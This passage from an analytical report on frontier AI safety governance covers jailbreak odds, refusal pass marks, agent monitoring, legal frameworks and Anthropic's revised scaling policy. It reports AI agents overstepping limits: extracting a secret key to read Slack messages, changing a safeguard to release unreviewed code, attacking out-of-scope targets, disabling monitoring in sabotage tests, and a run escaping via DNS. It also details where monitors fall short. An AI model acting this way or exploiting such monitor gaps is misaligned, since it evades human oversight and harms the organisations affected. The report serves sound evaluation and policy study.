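| Filter misses a tenth; ban after ten attempts | 0.85% | 10 | 8% |
| The same, but the attacker opens ten accounts | 0.85% | 100 | 57% |

A developer therefore needs to know how often the filter misses attacks that have already got past the model's refusals. This rate may be much higher than the filter's miss rate on attacks in general. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its filters "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that they are less likely to share a weakness. It hasn't published how often both fail on the same attack.

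Account bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the developer bans an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 57 percent to about 8 percent. But an attacker who can open ten accounts can still make all 100 attempts, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the developer checks new customers. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring how many accounts its testers can create before the company notices.

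The attempts may not be independent either, because someone may send the same jailbreak many times. If they make 100 attempts with only ten methods, each of which always works or always fails, their chance of success is again about 8 percent. But a method that works will keep working, for them and for anyone they share it with, until the developer repairs the weakness. A first success is therefore less likely but more damaging, which is a good reason for OpenAI to give priority to jailbreaks that people can reuse.

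One success matters more for some dangers than for others. OpenAI argues that someone making a biological weapon would need tailored help at many steps, so a single leaked answer is less worrying. If the person needed five separate successes in 100 independent attempts, their chance would be about 0.2 percent. A universal jailbreak would remove most of that protection, since one discovery could provide all five answers. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit might be enough.

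### Meta's pass marks

Meta has published targets for how often a model should refuse requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Before Meta releases a model rated above moderate, the model should refuse or respond safely to at least 80 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a test from SecureBio. It should also do so 40 percent of the time "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio".

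The second number could mean that the model must reach 40 percent against every attack in the collection, or that it must average 40 percent across them. Suppose the collection has five attacks, and the model refuses half the requests under four of them and none under the fifth. It would average 40 percent and pass on the second reading, even though the fifth attack defeats it completely. Meta's word "all" fits the first reading better.

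Even on that reading, an attacker could get unsafe answers to as many as 60 percent of their requests. Someone with ten dangerous questions might get six answers on the first try, and could then reword the other four. On its own, this is a weak standard for a model that Meta has judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

Meta presents the numbers as an illustration and doesn't treat them as sufficient. It also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack well enough to reduce the risk to moderate, and it may raise the pass marks for more dangerous models. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be of little use to an attacker. SecureBio has noted that such answers vary considerably in risk.

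SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models give some idea of how hard it is to reach Meta's 80 percent mark. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Sol refused 66.2 percent. If Meta runs and scores its test in the same way, Astra would have narrowly passed this half of it and Sol would have failed. But Astra also refused more harmless requests, 4.7 percent compared with 1 percent for Sol. OpenAI's account of these tests gives no score under attack, so the results can't be compared with the 40 percent mark.

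### Monitoring agents

Refusals and filters deal mainly with what people ask for, so a developer also has to watch what the model does to catch misbehaviour by the model itself. When Astra works as an agent, a monitoring system checks its instructions, reasoning and actions for signs that Astra has gone beyond what the user wanted, for instance by deleting data or sending private files elsewhere. If the problem looks serious, the system can pause or end the task.

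The monitor runs in parallel with the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance. This keeps the agent fast, but OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For example, an agent could delete a database before the monitor finishes reviewing the action. A developer could make the agent wait for approval before any action it can't undo, but this would also slow down legitimate work.

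Coverage also varies between products. Some software sends Astra each request with nothing to link it to earlier ones. The monitor can raise an alert about such a request, but it can't check the whole task or automatically pause it. Customers who connect Astra to important systems in this way have less protection than someone using it in ChatGPT.

Monitoring takes a lot of compute because a second model has to read much of what the first one writes and does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research jobs adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the model, so jobs that keep 10,000 chips busy would need about 2,000 more for the monitors. For its public release of Astra, OpenAI mentioned only a "significant compute cost". A developer that is short of chips will be tempted to monitor fewer tasks or use a weaker monitor, and customers would have trouble noticing either change.

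To test its monitors, OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks along with secret instructions to commit sabotage, such as turning off monitoring or moving protected weights. The model worked in a copy of some of the company's internal systems, so it could do no real damage. A monitor built for the experiment, which saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly all the successful sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses was less dependable and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, the only one that immediately pages the security team. Lower-priority alerts wait in a queue, so the team may see them too late to stop a fast-moving agent.

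The reasoning that models write out as they work is becoming a less reliable basis for monitoring, so developers will need other ways to detect misbehaviour.

### Training against unauthorised acts

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment training, which in this case means teaching the model to stay within its instructions and respect restrictions even when ignoring them would help it finish a task. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second line of defence.

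OpenAI's clearest result comes from a trap it built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks after the Hugging Face incident. It planted a second copy of the secret text that the model had to find. This copy was in the test's supporting systems, which the model had no permission to attack but could break into more easily than its assigned target. Sol made a serious attempt to break into those systems in 55.4 percent of runs (OpenAI's 1 September announcement said 56 percent). Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task in 1.3 percent of runs.

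Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public services, and OpenAI chose tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, so Sol's score doesn't measure how often it would misbehave for an ordinary customer. Astra's score of zero is also limited evidence, because OpenAI planted only two services for it to attack. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on imitations of this test, although it does penalise cheating in training in general.

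Other tests found a smaller improvement, or some remaining misbehaviour:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in office and browser tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
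| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The fourth row gives results without the standard instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. With those instructions, Sol's rate fell to 8.0 percent and Astra's to 3.0 percent. A simple written rule can therefore have much of the effect of alignment training in a model that lacks that training, but it adds little for a model that already behaves well.

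The last row is closest to normal use, because OpenAI based the test on 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 serious flags. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that would have stopped it from releasing unreviewed code. Such behaviour is rare, but at that rate a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

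The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more worrying behaviour. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

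These results show that Astra's restraint in one setting didn't fully carry over to another. They don't contradict OpenAI's zero, because the two tests gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. The institute noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved differently if it had judged the targets to be real. The same doubt applies to good results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting, so it didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence that Astra was aligned.

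OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The evidence more firmly supports the narrower claim that Astra was harder to misuse and better behaved than Sol in most of the tests OpenAI published. Whether this was enough depends on how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept, which it hasn't quantified.

### Whether to set a numerical limit

Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't state a maximum probability of catastrophe in their frameworks. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, but doesn't say how likely that harm must be for it to withhold a model. Two people who agree on every test result for Astra could therefore still disagree about releasing it, and the framework gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid this problem by setting the acceptable risk in advance.

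The usual reply is that the science of evaluation can't yet support such a limit. Google DeepMind makes a version of this argument when explaining why its assessments are partly subjective. The difficulty is real. To turn the protected Heron's uplift of 2 percentage points into a risk of catastrophe, its developer would also have to estimate how many people will try to make a pathogen and how many of those who succeed in the laboratory will carry out a deadly attack.

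| Assumption | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| People who make a serious attempt each year | 50 | 5 |
| Added chance of success in the laboratory | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that a success leads to a deadly attack | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Additional attacks | One every 20 years | One every 2,000 years |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, although they use the same trial result. More testing of Heron wouldn't narrow the gap, because the uncertainty is about people. A company that published a single figure would give a false impression of precision and could choose assumptions that let its model pass.

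This is a good argument against relying on a single estimate, but a weaker one against setting a limit. Suppose Heron's developer had promised to accept no more than one additional attack every 1,000 years. It would then have to explain why it believed the optimistic assumptions, and outsiders could challenge them. Without a limit, the developer still relies on those assumptions when it calls the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't state them. Governments could supply some of the missing estimates, since their intelligence agencies probably know more than an AI company about how many people are trying to make such weapons.

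A more modest option is to set limits on things developers can already measure, which wouldn't require predicting how many terrorists there are. These might include how often expert attackers get through all the layers of safeguards with a given amount of time and money, how quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak, and what share of an agent's harmful actions its monitors catch in time. OpenAI already lists measures of this kind in its framework, so it would only have to publish the values it requires.

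Such limits can still be too lenient. Meta's illustrative criteria for models that reach certain levels of ability include a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 percent on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, as the name suggests, a model could misbehave in half the cases and still pass. But outsiders can see how lenient the limit is and argue for a stricter one, because Meta published it. Developers would also have to replace the tests regularly, since a model may learn to pass a familiar test without becoming safer.

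## Who approves the decision and who can enforce it

Even if a framework sets a numerical limit, someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Senior executives make that decision at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and some of them are also responsible for the product. Until recently, outsiders could do little if they disagreed. California's law on safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

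### Who signs off

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the group's members and can approve or reject its recommendations. An appendix defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

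On paper, the committee has the unusual power to require safeguards, up to stopping a release. OpenAI agreed to this in commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The commitments also left the committee under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, calls this arrangement "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring" and argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly the company resumed training.

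The committee depends on staff to tell it when something is wrong, and those staff may work for people whose main job is building models. In July 2026, aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* reported that OpenAI's safety teams now came under a vice president for both research and safety, who reported to the chief research officer. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Combining safety with research lets safety staff influence a model early, but it also means they may have to recommend a delay to their own boss.

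Meta gives one executive, its Chief AI Officer, more control over the process. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk together assign a model's tier. After Meta has added safeguards, either can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve deployment, although a later passage in the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also leads the company's AI development. New launches must go through a risk review, and Meta's board provides general oversight, but the framework doesn't specify whether the review could block a model that the Chief AI Officer wanted to release.

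The two officers also receive every whistleblower report about breaches of the framework, so a report accusing the Chief AI Officer of a breach would go to the Chief AI Officer. Meta allows anonymous reports and promises to protect people who report in good faith. Anthropic handles this conflict of interest better by requiring that at least one board member receive any complaint about the official in charge of its policy.

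Google DeepMind has been less specific about who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response plan. The rule's examples are two councils within Google DeepMind "and/or" a compliance council at Google. The Google council is presumably further from the team that built the model, but the rule doesn't guarantee its involvement.

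At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

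| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Board, through general oversight |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified in the quoted rule | One or more internal councils | Not specified in the quoted rule |
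| Anthropic | Internal experts, usually with outside feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, whose approval is sometimes necessary |

Giving the decision to an executive who answers for the product makes some sense, because that person has the authority to delay it and can't blame anyone else if it causes harm. But the executive will feel the effects of a delay at once, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A separate official with the power to refuse would reduce that conflict of interest, but none of these companies gives such an official a clear veto over releases.

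### When outsiders must review the decision

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain in it why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must get an outside review of the report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. A heavily redacted report on a model below that threshold needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for one.

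The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic can withhold information from the reviewers only for legal reasons, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential details.

However, the reviewers can't stop a release. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The report covers models that are already in use, so the review may appear long after the decision it criticises. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside organisation to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

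OpenAI relies more on invitations, saying that it "may" seek outside opinions on its tests and safeguards. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The next month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including a co-leader of its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors less access, and said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. This is only the researchers' side of the dispute. METR was among the four organisations in the pilot that OpenAI announced in November, so the company has kept at least part of its promise.

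### How a developer builds a safety case

A reviewer needs a document to assess, such as a safety case, which engineers also write for aircraft and nuclear plants. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as an argument about a given context, so a case for one form of release doesn't carry over to another.

The company behind Heron, the invented model from the pathogen trial, might build its case like this:

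- **Claim:** Offering Heron through the company's own service will not make a deadly pathogen attack significantly more likely.
- **Argument:** An attacker would have to get past the safeguards or steal the weights. The safeguards remove nearly all the useful help, and the company's security would stop the groups most likely to attempt a theft.
- **Evidence:** In the trial, 4 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the protected model, compared with 2 of 100 who had only textbooks and a search engine. Security testers failed to copy the weights.
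- **Doubts:** The volunteers may have been less determined than a real attacker, someone may find a new jailbreak, and the trial may have been too small.

The last doubt is serious. The measured uplift is 2 percentage points, but chance alone could have moved the result a good deal. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is:

0.04 − 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100) = 0.02 ± 0.047

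The true uplift could therefore be anywhere from nothing to almost 7 points. If the company repeated the trial with 1,000 people in each group and got the same success rates, the range would shrink to between 0.5 and 3.5 points. Someone who reads only the claim and the headline result would not know that the company had skipped this step.

A safety case can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. AI developers face a similar temptation, since the people who write the safety case usually want the model to be approved.

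At Google DeepMind, once a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. The company makes the model generally available only after a governance body has found the case adequate for every level the model has reached. The company updates the case if later evidence, such as a new jailbreak, weakens it.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The procedure is still demanding, as described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese business news site:

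1. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
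4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The board's safety committee can see the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. The leader responsible for a run is also accountable for its safety case in performance reviews.

The dissent report addresses a weakness that OpenAI had just discovered. OpenAI's case for the run that escaped on 20 September had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, but the model reached it through the Domain Name System. A colleague assigned to attack that assumption might have asked about that route.

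The individual veto is a bigger change because leadership can reject the safety group's advice under the Preparedness Framework, whereas these guidelines let the head of safety stop a training run alone. The veto doesn't cover releases, and a chief executive could still replace a head of safety who used it too often. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them.

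### The European rules

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation. The European Union has come closest to doing so. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

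In the Code's safety and security chapter, each signatory decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept and explains why. It may then develop, release or use a model only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is too high or soon will be, the company must take three steps before proceeding:

1. Withhold the model, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
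2. Add safeguards or strengthen security.
3. Assess the risk again.

This rule resembles the promise companies made at Seoul, and it covers development as well as release. For each model, the signatory must also send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its conclusion, and in most cases it must let qualified outsiders test the model. The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge criteria that are too loose, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to enforce.

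### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own use of the model. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require a company to stop at any of them.

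SB 53 makes a company's safety commitments legally binding but lets the company decide what to commit to. It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

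| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| If the risk is too high | Under the Code, don't proceed until it is acceptable | Do what the company's framework says | Do what the company's framework says |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
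| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

If Heron's developer had annual sales of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million, while California could fine it at most about $1 million for one violation. A large company could treat the American fines as a minor expense. It might lose more money through lost customers or lawsuits if it were publicly found to have broken its own safety rules.

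### OpenAI's separate legal framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible in Europe. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees systemic risk in Europe.

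The document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its threshold is a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, in line with California's definition. It also covers manipulation and loss of control. Its third and highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the older framework's definition of Critical almost word for word.

However, the legal document omits the instruction to "halt further development". It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable without adding sufficient safeguards. It also says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies but doesn't state that other models may not be. If California's attorney general tried to enforce the halt clause, OpenAI could answer that the clause is in a different document.

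The attorney general could reply that the legal framework states that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company approves deployments. If OpenAI ignored the halt clause while continuing to advertise it, the state could also argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A court might accept either argument, but the case would be much simpler if the clause were in the legal framework. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in other documents.

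### The first European investigations

The European rules were first tested in October 2026, when the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

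Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. However, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

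The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since both sets of incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission has the power to act. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission because the agents attacked real organisations. But the companies had meant to keep the tests isolated, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as testing in real-world conditions.

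The outcome will affect more than these two companies. The severe tier is supposed to restrict development itself, and under the Code a signatory shouldn't continue developing a model whose risk is unacceptable. If the research exemption covers everything before release, Europe can enforce that rule only for models already on the market or about to reach it.

### Rewriting the framework to escape a duty

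A company that doesn't want to keep a promise can change it. Meta and Anthropic both changed theirs in 2026 without breaking the law. Meta removed its instruction to stop developing Critical models in April, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February.

California lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore weaken a rule and wait almost a month to explain why, and the law doesn't require the reasons to be good. The new version can't excuse an earlier breach, because the developer had to follow the old one while it was in force. New York's amended law has much the same rule.

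In Europe, a company would find it harder to escape its duty to reduce systemic risk by editing its framework, because that duty comes from the Act. If it deleted a sentence, it would still have to show that its models met the legal standard. Under the Code, it must also record its reasons for each change and give the AI Office the updated framework. It could still try to loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, and the office would have to show that the new criteria were inadequate.

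The companies' own rules make it somewhat harder to change their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI presents important changes to its legal framework to the Foundation's safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight", a weaker term than approval, and publishes them within 30 days.

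A company can also keep a rule but interpret it narrowly. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, and the group said OpenAI hadn't met this requirement. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule was meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework mentions that ability next to the rule, but only when describing the risk. OpenAI's legal framework, published three months later, omits the disputed rule.

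### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines what the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and compares the risks it covers with a large catalogue compiled at MIT. The paper finds that the framework asks OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of the risks in that catalogue, encourages the company to deploy models with "medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

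The framework's text supports the last finding, because the framework gives leadership the final say on whether the remaining risk is small enough. A chief executive could therefore release a High model against the advice of every safety specialist in the company without breaking the approval procedure.

The other findings are weaker. OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophes, so it naturally omits most of a catalogue that includes everyday harms such as bias and misinformation. Version 2 has no medium tier and leaves models below High to OpenAI's ordinary safety work, but it does not encourage their release.

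The paper's title also sets a standard that hardly any company policy could meet, because someone has to make the final decision and no document can guarantee that they will make it well. The framework does contain firm requirements, including safeguards before a High model is released and security while it is being developed. An executive who released such a model with no safeguards would clearly violate the framework. The executive does have discretion over what counts as sufficient, but a regulator making that decision would have some discretion too.

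The more useful comparison is with a framework that somebody outside the company could enforce. When the paper appeared, no law required OpenAI to follow its own rules. California has since passed such a law, but the document OpenAI designated as its framework under that law doesn't contain the halt clause. Coggins and colleagues are therefore still largely right about the severe tier, where a guarantee would matter most.

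## Whether to hold back when competitors do not

In February 2026, Anthropic made its commitment to hold back depend more on what its competitors do. For more than two years, it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, with only a narrow exception for competitors' behaviour. It now promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions.

### The old promise and its replacement

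Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment, made in September 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It was the last version of the policy to include that commitment.

Stopping was the default, but a footnote allowed an exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

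In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company dropped that default. Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic's own doubts made it harder to persuade anyone else to act.
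- Governments had moved slowly, and policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models, such as keeping out the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by writing easy requirements for those later models, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's own plans can fall far short of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that can automate top research teams, it recommends that a developer show that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic itself plans, among other things, to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which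 pays outsiders to find them. A company could do that and still be far from meeting the recommended standard. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap aren't binding either, but it will grade itself on them in public and try not to lower a goal merely because the company has missed it.

### What would still make Anthropic delay

An appendix on competitors sets out the remaining conditions. A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

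| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
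| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises would make Anthropic delay in a close race against a careless competitor, where the old promise would have put it at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The promises in the first two rows also don't apply to a model that could help design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research.

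If Anthropic continues in a close race, it must explain its decision. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company promises to admit when its own models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the total.

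Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence remains in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

Nine months after it stopped promising to hold back, Anthropic did so without an agreement that its competitors would do the same. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve its alignment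 work and the security of its weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's case for the rewrite has four premises:

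1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer stops, the others will carry on.
3. Those with the weakest protections will then set the pace.
4. The developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry.

If all four are true, a lone pause could leave the world less safe, and a company shouldn't promise one unconditionally.

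Risk does depend on every developer, but how much one company can reduce it by stopping varies with the type of danger. Suppose a rival already sells an unprotected model that is as good as Heron, the invented model from the pathogen trial. An attacker can use the rival's model, so withdrawing Heron would achieve little. Loss of control is different, because each company's model can go wrong separately. If two companies each have a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, and the two chances are independent, the total risk is:

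1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75 percent

If one company stops, the risk falls to 5 percent. The pause has nearly halved the danger even though the rival has changed nothing.

It is uncertain whether competitors would carry on if Anthropic paused, and Anthropic's own history gives some reason to doubt that they would. It credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so rivals that copied Anthropic's framework might not copy a pause. But Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by its influence on other companies,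 so it can't simply assume that a pause would not influence them.

Whether a pause would hand the lead to careless developers depends on who is next in line and how long the pause lasts. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 percent of a 6 to 12 month lead. It could let another American company move ahead, but Anthropic's closest American competitors also have safety frameworks. A year-long pause could pass the lead to developers with much weaker protections.

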